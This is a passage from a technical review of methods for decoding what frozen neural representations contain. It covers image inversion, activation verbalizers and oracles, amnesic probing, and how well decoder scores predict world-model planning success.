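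Here $\Phi$ is the frozen network, and $R$ penalizes unnatural pictures, for example those with abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Many pictures can fit the same representation. Mahendran and Vedaldi produced five different versions of one photograph from the 1,000 numbers just before an image classifier's softmax, all practically equivalent for the classifier.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder instead, with the squared error of the pixels as its loss. The best possible decoder for this loss outputs the average of all the pictures that could have produced the representation:

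$$f(r_0) = \mathbb E[x \mid r = r_0].$$

If a representation doesn't determine whether the ball is at column 40 or column 60, the average of the possible images shows two half-transparent balls. Blur in this average therefore indicates what the representation doesn't determine.

The trained decoder recovered colours and the rough positions of objects even from the last layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method gave sharper pictures from the higher layers but lost the colours and positions. The difference probably comes from the two objectives. When the objective is to match the representation, a wrong colour adds little error if colour only faintly affects the representation. When a decoder is trained on pixels, using even a faint trace of colour lowers its error. Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's weights together with the decoder, which gave much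 lower errors from the higher layers. They took the difference in error as an estimate of how much picture information AlexNet loses because its training rewards only classification.

The same method can compare encoders. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, trained identical decoders on SigLIP, which learned only to match pictures with captions, and on SigLIP2, which also learned to write captions and predict hidden parts of pictures. They used two encoders to score the reconstructions, measuring how similar each encoder's outputs were for the reconstruction and the original. SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher at all four picture sizes. However, one of the scoring encoders was SigLIP2 itself, which may favour the details that SigLIP2 keeps.

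### Details supplied by the decoder

A decoder that outputs pictures also learns what pictures usually look like. This knowledge, its *prior*, can supply details that the representation lacks. Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained a decoder to produce colour pictures from hand-designed descriptions of edges, computed from grey versions of photographs. The decoder often coloured grass, trees, sky and sea correctly, but it left some people grey and occasionally chose a wrong colour.

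The edge descriptions carry usable information about colour, because the texture of grass predicts green. But the rule that grass is green is in the decoder's weights, so a researcher who saw only the coloured output might wrongly conclude that the edge descriptions record colour.

With a squared-error loss, uncertain details at least come out blurred or grey. A generative decoder removes this warning sign. *FeatInv* (2025), for example, feeds a frozen network's representation into a pretrained diffusion model, which outputs a realistic picture. Suppose such a decoder draws one picture at random from those compatible with the representation. For any quantity in the picture, its expected squared error is then twice that of the average, so

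$$R^2_{\text{sample}} = 2R^2_{\text{average}} - 1.$$

If the representation contains no information about the ball's column, the decoder still draws a sharp ball at a random column. Every picture looks perfect, but the $R^2$ for the column is −1.

Researchers who reconstruct what people see from their brain activity have studied this problem most closely. Shirakawa and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, found that recent methods that use generative models produced realistic pictures but generalised poorly. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) summarises their explanation, which is that the brain signal mostly determines a category from the decoder's training data and the diffusion model fills in the rest. According to *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), researchers have even obtained convincing pictures from randomised brain data by generating many and keeping the best.

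Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BrainBits*, measured how much of the signal such a decoder needs. They used a linear map to reduce about 14,000 measurements from a brain scan to 50 numbers, and trained the rest of the method on those. The resulting pictures achieved between 75% and 100% of the original score, depending on which of four similarity measures they used.

A strong generative decoder can therefore hide differences between encoders. If the decoder needs only 50 numbers' worth of information, two encoders that both supply that much will score about the same, whatever else they contain.

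### Why squared error favours the background

Choosing no target doesn't make the comparison neutral, because the loss still determines which details count. If $v_k$ is the variance of pixel $k$ and $R_k^2$ is the score for that pixel, the score for the whole picture is

$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_k v_k R_k^2}{\sum_k v_k}.$$

Suppose the pictures are 100 by 100 pixels and the ball covers 80 of them. Model A represents the background perfectly and ignores the ball. If the mean squared error on the ball's pixels is twice the average variance per pixel, A's $R^2$ is $1 - 2 \times 80/10{,}000 = 0.984$. Model B represents the ball perfectly but captures only 90% of the background's variance, so its $R^2$ is about 0.90. A scores higher, even though it is useless for finding the ball.

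Scardecchia and Yang (2026) constructed a similar case in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*. Each observation consisted of 2 numbers that changed predictably and 100 numbers of fresh noise, all with about the same variance, so losing both predictable numbers would lower the reconstruction's $R^2$ by only about 2/102, or 0.02. They trained one encoder for reconstruction and another to make the representations of successive observations predictable from each other, then froze both. The second encoder's representation gave very poor reconstructions, but a probe recovered the two predictable numbers from it with an error about a hundred times smaller than from the first encoder's.

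*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) shows the same tendency in real photographs. An autoencoder first learned the directions in which the pictures varied most, which were of little use for recognising objects. The low-variance directions remained informative.

### Recoverability in nine image networks

When a decoder reconstructs a whole picture from a deep layer, the result reflects the combined effects of all the earlier layers and the decoder's prior. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid much of this by inverting one layer at a time. They studied nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Because a convolutional layer applies the same filters to many small patches of its input, they sampled one patch from each of 40,000 training pictures and 8,000 test pictures.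 They then trained a decoder to reconstruct each patch from the layer's output for it, and defined *recoverability* as the decoder's $R^2$.

Their main decoder is linear and has an exact least-squares solution, so unequal tuning can't affect it. For each layer, they compared the trained filters with random filters that received the same patches. They also trained new filters of the same size specifically for reconstruction, to get an approximate upper limit on reconstruction quality.

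In seven of the nine networks, the recoverability of layers with filters larger than one pixel fell from about 1.0 at the start of the network to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the end. Recoverability depended less consistently on depth than on how much a layer has to compress its input. Four layers of ResNet-50 have identical dimensions, but their recoverability was 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The layer with 0.85 had much simpler input, in which about half as many directions accounted for 98% of the variance.

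The effect of training was small and inconsistent. Across 13 networks, including four versions trained on smaller pictures, the average difference between trained and random filters ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18. It was negative in 10 of them, so training usually made the input slightly harder to recover. A classifier doesn't need to preserve its input, so this isn't a defect.

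Spiridonov and colleagues then checked whether a bigger decoder would change these results. They added an MLP to the linear decoder, with up to 16 times as many intermediate units as the layer has outputs, and tested four layers in each of five networks. The scores did not always level off as the decoder grew. The last increase in size changed $R^2$ by less than 0.01 in only 63% of the cases, so the scores are lower bounds. The difference between trained and random filters was more stable. Its sign was the same with the linear decoder and the largest one in 18 of 20 cases. Its size changed by a median of 0.010 and at most 0.061, so they treat effects below about 0.01 as too small to interpret. Several of the networks' average differences are below that.

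Even when the sign is stable, $R^2$ can rank the filters differently from mutual information. Suppose a patch has one direction with variance 100 and ten with variance 1. One encoder keeps only the first direction, another keeps only the other ten, and both add noise of variance 0.01.

| Encoder keeps | $R^2$ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| One direction with variance 100 | 0.91 | 6.6 bits |
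| Ten directions with variance 1 | 0.09 | 33.3 bits |

Each direction contributes $\tfrac12 \log_2(1 + \text{variance}/\text{noise})$ bits to the mutual information, so large variances count for much less than they do in $R^2$. Spiridonov and colleagues compared trained and random filters in a simplified model of four ResNet-18 layers, where they could calculate recoverability and mutual information exactly. The two measures gave opposite rankings in 6 of 16 comparisons.

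Another exact test, on tiny black-and-white patches, compared filters trained for a task with random ones. The linear decoder gave the same ranking as mutual information in 68% of pairs, and the best possible decoder did so in 90%.

Comparing recoverability across networks is harder, because each layer's decoder is trained to reconstruct that layer's own input. The last layer of a VGG16 scored 0.98 when the network was trained on ten classes of small pictures and 0.75 when it was trained on 100. But averaged over all layers, the gap between the two networks was 0.124 with trained filters and 0.123 with random ones, so it seems to come from the layers' inputs rather than from the trained filters.

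### Pixel decoders for world models

World models such as LeWM don't output pictures, so researchers have to train a pixel decoder afterwards to see what the models predict. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) trained decoders for two LeWM models that represent each frame with 192 numbers. One model is for TwoRooms, where an agent moves through a doorway, and the other is for PushT, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block.

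The TwoRooms decoder was much more accurate than the PushT decoder. Its squared error was 324 times smaller than that of always outputting the average picture, an $R^2$ of 0.997. In PushT, the error was only 3.7 times smaller on fresh frames, an $R^2$ of 0.73. A blurry prediction in PushT may therefore be due to the decoder rather than the world model. An earlier PushT test gave a ratio of 7.1, which is probably too high because the test split the data by frame instead of by episode.

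Bansal and colleagues separate the decoder's errors from the world model's by comparing the real future frame with two decoded pictures, one from that frame's own representation and one from the predicted representation. Only differences between the two decoded pictures count as prediction errors. In one TwoRooms episode, the predicted agent got stuck at the wall while the real one went through the doorway. The picture decoded from the real frame's representation showed the agent correctly, so the error came from the world model.

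Bansal and colleagues go too far in attributing any difference between the first two pictures to the decoder, since the encoder may have discarded the missing detail. When we compare two world models, a blurrier picture from one of them could likewise be due to the decoder or the encoder, and a separate probe can help determine which.

In *Motion-Guided Contrastive Regularization for Latent World Models*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of pixel decoder on LeWM and on their modified version of it, using scenes where a robot arm moves a cube in front of varied backgrounds. The pictures from LeWM kept the general layout but blurred the gripper and the cube. MLP probes also recovered the robot's position less accurately from LeWM, with an average error of 13.0 cm, compared with 3.6 cm from the modified version. The blur was therefore at least partly due to LeWM's representation.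 The probes also measured the difference in centimetres, which wasn't possible from the pictures.

### Decoders that answer in words

A *verbalizer* is a language model that receives activations from another model, the *subject*, and describes them or answers questions about them. Three methods are common.

*Patchscopes* needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the subject. The researcher runs text such as "United States" through the subject, takes one token's vector, and inserts it into the verbalizer while the verbalizer processes a prompt such as "The currency of this country is". The verbalizer then completes the sentence. If the two models differ, the researcher first has to fit a linear map with a constant between their representations.

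*Latent interpretation tuning* (LIT) inserts the vectors of all the tokens and fine-tunes the verbalizer on LatentQA, a collection of questions and answers about activations. *Activation oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extend this approach by also training on classification tasks and on predicting the surrounding text from activations. In one demonstration, the subject gave clues to the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle named the word.

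Verbalizers, the decoders that produce text, have a much stronger prior than image decoders. They have learned facts about the world as well as what text looks like, so a correct answer can come from the subject model's activations or from the verbalizer's own training.

### Li and colleagues' tests of verbalizers

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested where verbalizers' answers come from. They call information *privileged* if it is accessible from a model's internal states but not from prompting. They began with six kinds of question from earlier evaluations of verbalizers, such as what currency a country uses or what sport an athlete plays. The subject and the verbalizer were copies of the same model. As a baseline, they gave the model the original text and the question, without activations.

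| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The baseline matched LIT on average for Llama and beat it for Ministral, so a high score on these questions doesn't require privileged information. About three quarters of the baseline's lead for Ministral came from questions about which constellation a star belongs to.

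The verbalizer never receives the text, but it could in effect reconstruct it. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to recover a text from Llama's activations at layer 15. They gave the recovered text to an ordinary Llama and asked it the same questions. Its average accuracy was again 0.64. Recovery from a single token's vector was less accurate. The result fits the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost always give different vectors.

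Li and colleagues next invented people, each with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the subject on their biographies so that only the subject had learned these facts. In the first version, the attributes matched stereotypes about the names. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, but the model given only the text was also right 36% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers fitted the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones that the subject had learned.

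In the last version, both the names and the attributes were made up. Li and colleagues varied which model had learned the facts. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes.

| Subject trained on the facts | Verbalizer trained on the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| No | Yes | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The scores depended on the verbalizer's training and hardly at all on the subject's. In the third row, the subject had never encountered the facts, so a faithful verbalizer should have scored close to zero. Some of the correct answers may be guesses, because the enlarged dataset for the fine-tuned verbalizers had at most ten possible answers per attribute. But even guesses from the right list must come from the verbalizer, not the subject.

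These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and don't show that verbalizers can never report privileged information. The secret words in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments were also absent from the text, and the oracle found them, although clues in a text can reveal a word that doesn't appear in it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) acknowledges that text reconstruction makes oracles hard to evaluate.

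### Blind spots in fine-tuned oracles

Training a new decoder on each model can backfire when the decoders are activation oracles. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five secret words without saying it. They then trained one oracle on each copy's activations and another on the original model's.

For the copies trained only on this game, the original model's oracle named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word did so 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a copy with the same secret word only 35%. The differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse all attempts to extract the word.

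Information about the secret word was still present in the oracles' late layers, where linear probes identified the word far more often than the 20% expected from guessing. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effect of fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 of the oracles, the probability of the right word rose again. A plausible explanation is that the oracles learned to ignore the secret word because it affected all the activations in training but was never the answer to a question.

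An oracle trained on model A may therefore omit something that is always present in A, while an oracle trained on model B includes it in its output. The researcher would wrongly conclude that B contains more information about it.

### Controls for comparing two models

Comparing two models can still be unfair when the same verbalizer is used for both. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to verbalize Llama's activations with LIT, its average accuracy on the six kinds of question was 0.08, compared with 0.64 for a Llama verbalizer. Had they used Ministral to compare Llama with Ministral, Llama's activations would have seemed to contain almost none of the information tested. A fair comparison needs a verbalizer or image decoder that works about equally well on both models. Researchers can check this by testing the decoder on simple facts about the input that both representations are known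 to contain.

Mayo and colleagues propose three further measurements, which also suit comparisons between AI models. One is a floor, the score the same decoder gets when trained on random noise instead of activations. Another is a ceiling, the score when the generator receives perfect inputs. The third is a curve showing how the score changes as the decoder receives more numbers from the representation. If the curves for both models are flat after 50 numbers, a tie is little evidence about the rest of their representations.

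For text, the floor should also include a model that receives only the input. The questions have to separate information in the subject from information already in the verbalizer. Li and colleagues suggest using inputs to which the subject and the verbalizer respond differently, and checking whether the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the subject's activations. To compare A with B, a researcher could train A and B on different invented facts and train the verbalizer on neither set. A's facts should then appear in descriptions of A but not of B.

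Evaluations also need to count false positives. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalizers on models fine-tuned around different words. The word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models that had nothing to do with it, so its appearance in a description of the model fine-tuned around it was weak evidence that the verbalizer had detected the fine-tuning.

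Free text is also hard to score. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, got higher accuracy from all four of their oracles by listing the possible secret words and comparing the probabilities the oracle gave each one. The confidence the oracles stated in words was useless. Listing the answers requires choosing a target in advance, but the researcher can then also train an ordinary probe for it. If the probe finds the secret word in both models and the oracle finds it in only one, the difference probably comes from the oracle.

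## Does more decodable information mean a better model?

Even if a fair comparison finds that model A's representation contains more accessible information about the ball's column than model B's, A may not use the column when it names the object in the picture, and a robot built on A may not catch more balls than one built on B. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change the representation and watch the outputs. They also have to measure performance on a task to learn whether the information helps.

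### Information that a model doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They built versions of the training data that each kept one grammatical property constant. In one version, every main verb is in the past tense, so tense can't help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of sentence pairs from the full dataset.

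MLP probes then predicted the tense of new sentences, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. For one network, the probe scored 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training. Across four networks and three properties, the difference was at most 2.6 points.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random word vectors instead, the scores for tense fell to between 61% and 64%, but were again almost the same whether or not the training data varied in tense.

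Ravichander and colleagues also used an artificial task, in which a network judged whether two strings begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random, and a probe could detect it well above chance, although the insertion was irrelevant to the task. Shrinking the representation lowered the probe's score but left the network's accuracy about the same. If a probe scores higher on one model than on another for information the task doesn't require, the first model may therefore just have more room in its representation.

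### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing a property from BERT's last representation and measuring how well BERT's head still predicted words. They trained a linear classifier for the property and removed each direction $w$ that it used:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

They then trained a new classifier on what remained, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All figures in the table are percentages.

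| Property | Most common label | Probe | Words, before removal | Words, after removal | Words, after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe for the start of a phrase beat the most common label by 26 points, yet removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. The probe for named entities beat it by only 7 points, but removing that information lowered BERT's accuracy by 11 points. BERT could see the words it had to predict in these tests, which made the scores high. With the words hidden, removing part of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, and removing phrase starts lowered it by less than a point. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and how much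 removing the property lowered BERT's accuracy was 0.085. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase-start result shows that a high probe score doesn't imply that the model uses the information.

Barez and colleagues point out that the method depends on removing the property and nothing else. INLP often removes much more. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and needed 779 projections to remove 41 types of grammatical relation from vectors with 768 numbers. Word prediction accuracy fell to 8.7%, but the same number of random projections lowered it further, to 4.7%.

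They then tried two more precise methods. For each category, *mean projection* removes the direction from the average of all other cases to the average of that category. LEACE also uses the labels to find a small set of directions, and it provably removes all linear information about the property. After they removed part of speech, word prediction accuracy was 86.9% with mean projection and 90.2% with LEACE, compared with about 94% after random removal. BERT's head seems to use part of speech, but probably much less than the original drop of 32 points suggested.

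### Why removing one direction isn't enough

A common shortcut is to remove only the single direction that a probe uses to decode a property. If the model's accuracy barely changes, researchers conclude that the model doesn't need the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, objects that the property may still be in the representation.

Suppose a representation stores the ball's column twice, as $(x, x)$, and the probe uses only the first entry. Removing that entry leaves $(0, x)$. The old probe fails, but a refitted one can still predict the column perfectly from the second entry. The removal ruins the model's output if its head uses the first entry and has no effect if it uses the second. The experiment doesn't test whether the model needs the column in either case.

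Jiang checked this on small transformers and recurrent networks trained on tasks such as *parity*, which means tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd. When Jiang removed one direction, refitted probes came within 0.02 of their original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases.

Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 of the 128 directions. On parity and on a task of combining permutations, removing one direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger set eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above guessing in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated at most 4%. The models therefore seemed to depend on the information, although they had seemed not to need it when only one direction was removed.

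One training run of Mamba, a recurrent architecture, gave the opposite result. Removing 23 directions lowered a new parity probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where guessing gives 50%, but the model still solved the task. So the model in that run didn't need the linearly decodable parity information at that layer.

The other results are less clear-cut. INLP often removed its maximum of 100 directions and a probe could still do better than guessing, so the removal was incomplete. The removed directions may also have carried other information that the model needed, and removing random directions doesn't control for this. Information in a nonlinear form can also survive any removal based on linear probes.

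### Geometric constraints in language models

Another way to test whether a model uses the information is to ask it directly. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) did this in *Decodable but Not Actionable* with eight language models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They converted technical drawings from a public collection into text that listed each line, circle or point with its coordinates. They then asked the models how two of these elements were related, with eight possible answers, including "parallel", "tangent" and "no constraint".

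For the probe, they averaged the model's vectors over each element's text, joined the two averages and trained a logistic regression on the result. Training and test pairs came from different drawings. To get the model's own answer, they gave the model the drawing and the beginning of a line stating the constraint between the two elements, then took whichever of the eight labels had the most probable first token. They tested both methods on the same 2,000 pairs for each model, 250 per relation. The score is F1 averaged over the relations, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.125.

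| Model | Probe | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.683 | 0.095 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.699 | 0.072 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.691 | 0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.709 | 0.257 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.725 | 0.344 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.714 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.716 | 0.141 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.716 | 0.129 |

The probe scores were all within 0.042 of each other, but the best model's answers scored twelve times as high as the worst model's. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Ranking the models by probe score would put it ahead of Qwen2.5-7B, whose answers were far better.

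The comparison favours the probe, which learned from thousands of labelled pairs while the models had no examples. Correcting for each model's general preference for certain labels raised the scores of the models' answers to between 0.142 and 0.380. Giving Qwen2.5-3B four examples raised its score only from 0.089 to 0.138.

Fine-tuning made much more difference. LoRA training on just 400 labelled pairs raised the scores of three models' answers to between 0.637 and 0.699. Probes trained on the same pairs scored 0.611 to 0.627, and decision trees given only the coordinates scored at most 0.484. The pretrained representations were therefore useful, even though the models had hardly used them for this question. LoRA also changes the representation, so these gains don't prove that the models only lacked a way to output what they already encoded.

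Liang, Cheng and Wajid also tried to steer the model's answers. They added the average difference between parallel and unconstrained pairs to its vectors. At most 7% of the answers switched to "parallel", about as many as with random directions.

Such a gap can exist even when the information reaches the output, as an example from Ravulapalli and Chadha shows. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1, and suppose the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of $Z - 2$. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0. A probe on the representation can be right every time the model is wrong, but so can a decoder that receives only the two scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha also compared the two kinds of decoder on 193 errors by the language model Pythia-1.4B. They found no detectable advantage for the representation over the output scores, though the decoders had little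 training data.

Information that a model doesn't act on can still be useful to someone who adds a decoder. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, trained linear probes to predict from a robot-control model's frozen representation whether an attempt would succeed. They then sampled several actions from the model and used a probe to choose among them. The success rate on a plate-pushing task rose from 26.7% to 44.3%. The method also helped on a second task, but not on all tasks, and it needs extra computation.

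### The frozen-decoder protocol for world models

Even information that a model certainly uses may not improve its performance. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) studied this in LeWM, the world model that Vakalis compared with TD-MPC2. LeWM is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), meaning it predicts the representation of the next observation rather than its pixels. A planner uses these predictions to choose actions, so better predictions ought to produce better plans.

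Cheung and He trained an MLP decoder $D$ to recover the true physical state $s$, such as the positions of objects, from encodings of real observations. They then froze the decoder and applied it to the encoding $z_{t+1}$ of the real next observation and to the model's prediction $\hat z_{t+1}$:

$$E_{\text{repr}} = d\big(D(z_{t+1}), s_{t+1}\big), \qquad E_{\text{pred}} = d\big(D(\hat z_{t+1}), s_{t+1}\big), \qquad E_{\text{excess}} = E_{\text{pred}} - E_{\text{repr}}.$$

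Here $d$ is the squared error of each part of the state, divided by that part's variance and averaged. The *representation error* $E_{\text{repr}}$ doesn't involve the predictor. The *prediction error* $E_{\text{pred}}$ includes errors from the encoder, decoder and predictor, and the *excess error* $E_{\text{excess}}$ is the part that the predictor adds. If the predictor is perfect, the excess error is zero however bad the decoder is. Fitting the decoder only to real observations matters because a decoder fitted to predictions could learn to correct the predictor's systematic errors.

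These were the errors in three simulated environments before any further training.

| Environment | Representation error | Prediction error | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing a block) | 0.00260 | 0.00334 | 0.00074 |
| TwoRoom (moving through a doorway) | 0.00003 | 0.01017 | 0.01014 |
| OGBench-Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | 0.24421 | 0.24492 | 0.00071 |

On OGBench-Cube, the excess is only 0.3% of the prediction error. Almost all the error was present before the predictor ran, so the decoder provides almost no information about how good the predictions are. The prediction error alone would not have shown this. The predictor was also poor there, with a larger error than assuming that everything keeps moving at the same speed.

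### Better predictions without better plans

Cheung and He trained the released models for five more epochs (passes through the training data), with three random seeds. After each epoch on PushT, they measured the prediction error and how often a planner using the model reached its goal in 50 test tasks. They repeated the planning with three seeds. The last column covers tasks in which the block starts in a position that is rare in the training data.

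| Extra epochs | Prediction error | Planning success | Success from rare positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00334 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 0.00227 | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 0.00211 | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 0.00207 | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 0.00203 | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 0.00201 | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The first epoch cut the error by 32% and raised planning success by 4.4 points. After that, the error kept falling for every training seed, but planning success stayed flat. Over the 15 checkpoints from epochs 1 to 5, error and planning success were almost uncorrelated (−0.010).

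The decoder never trained on predicted encodings, so it might give unreliable answers for them. Cheung and He therefore also measured the distance between the predicted and the real encoding, which needs no decoder. Across the 15 checkpoints, this distance had a correlation of 0.85 with the excess error and, like that error, kept falling while planning performance stayed flat.

Planning might also have stopped improving because 94% is close to the maximum. But success from the rare starting positions began at 80%, which left plenty of room to improve, and it didn't rise after the first epoch either.

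The flat stretch is still weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. If cutting error had kept helping at the same rate as in the first epoch, the last four epochs would have added only about one point in total. Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation can't detect differences smaller than 4 to 7 points, so the relationship could easily have looked flat even if it hadn't changed.

TwoRoom provides stronger evidence. Further training cut the prediction error by 93%, but planning success changed by −0.7 points (95% interval −4.2 to +3.1). Success started between 82% and 88%, depending on the planning seed, so it could have risen. Cheung and He don't claim to know why it didn't. The initial error of 0.010 corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.99, so the predictions may already have been good enough for this planner.

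Cheung and He originally wanted to test an extra training objective that taught the encoder to represent the physical state. On TwoRoom, this objective cut the error by 92%, while five epochs of ordinary training cut it by 93%. Without that comparison, the objective would have looked very successful.

### When frozen scores do predict performance

Decoder scores predict performance better when the system that performs the task learns from the same frozen representation. Such a system is itself a kind of decoder, with actions as its target, so it benefits from information that is easy to extract. (People who choose an image encoder by linear evaluation rely on this too.)

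In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) trained linear decoders on nine image encoders to predict the full state of simulated scenes, including each object's position, orientation, size and material. They also trained robot policies on the encoders, using 50 demonstrations per task. The decoders' average score correlated strongly with the policies' success in all three simulators and predicted it better than earlier measures such as ImageNet accuracy.

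*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) scored 14 frozen encoders without training a policy. Its score correlated strongly with success under two learning methods that rely directly on the frozen representation. Under a method that relies less on the representation, the score did not correlate positively with success on three sets of results. But that method's results vary a lot between random seeds, which alone could hide a correlation.

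*HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of 20 encoders on 24 tasks for two-armed robots. One of the best predictors of success with frozen encoders was how well a decoder could recover the robot's commanded motion from two camera frames taken 16 steps apart. Ranking the encoders by this measure still didn't identify the best one. Published scores for recognising objects or estimating depth didn't reliably predict success.

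The decoder for motion also failed to predict how much an encoder would gain from fine-tuning. On one of the two sets of tasks, policies using VGGT-Ω succeeded 50.0% of the time with the encoder frozen and 76.1% after fine-tuning, while those using DINOv2 went from 49.4% to 51.6%.

Decoding the fine-tuned representation can still be informative. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), fine-tuning DINOv2 raised a policy's success rate from 77.2% to 97.0%, and the $R^2$ of a probe for information relevant to the robot's actions rose from 0.24 to 0.81. However, the second probe score could only be measured after fine-tuning.

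Frozen scores can predict the result of fine-tuning when the new task builds on exactly what the decoder reads. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took 70 relations that language models have already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced the answers with arbitrary labels. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on the labels for some places, such as "crab" for Paris, without mentioning the continents. They then tested whether it gave the right labels for other places, such as "crab" for Munich.

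Before fine-tuning, they had measured how well a linear probe could predict the original answers. Within each of 11 models, this score correlated with accuracy on the new places at 0.87 to 0.92. The model's own accuracy on the original question correlated less strongly, at 0.63 to 0.74. The probe score's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for that accuracy, the numbers of answers and training examples, and how common the names are in text. But these correlations compare relations within one model, so they don't show that, of two models, the one with the higher probe score would learn a given relation better.

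For world models, it probably also matters whether researchers measure the error under the conditions in which the model will be used. Cheung and He measured the error of a single step predicted from a real observation, but a planner needs many steps in a row, each based on the model's previous predictions. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three versions of a world model for 100 steps on their own predictions and decoded the results into pictures. The similarity to the real pictures was 18.5, 25.7 and 27.9 decibels, where higher is better. Robot policies trained inside these models succeeded 61.4%, 68.0% and 71.2% of the time, in the same order. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and Tang and colleagues trained each decoder together with its world model, so the similarity scores partly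 reflect how well that joint training went.
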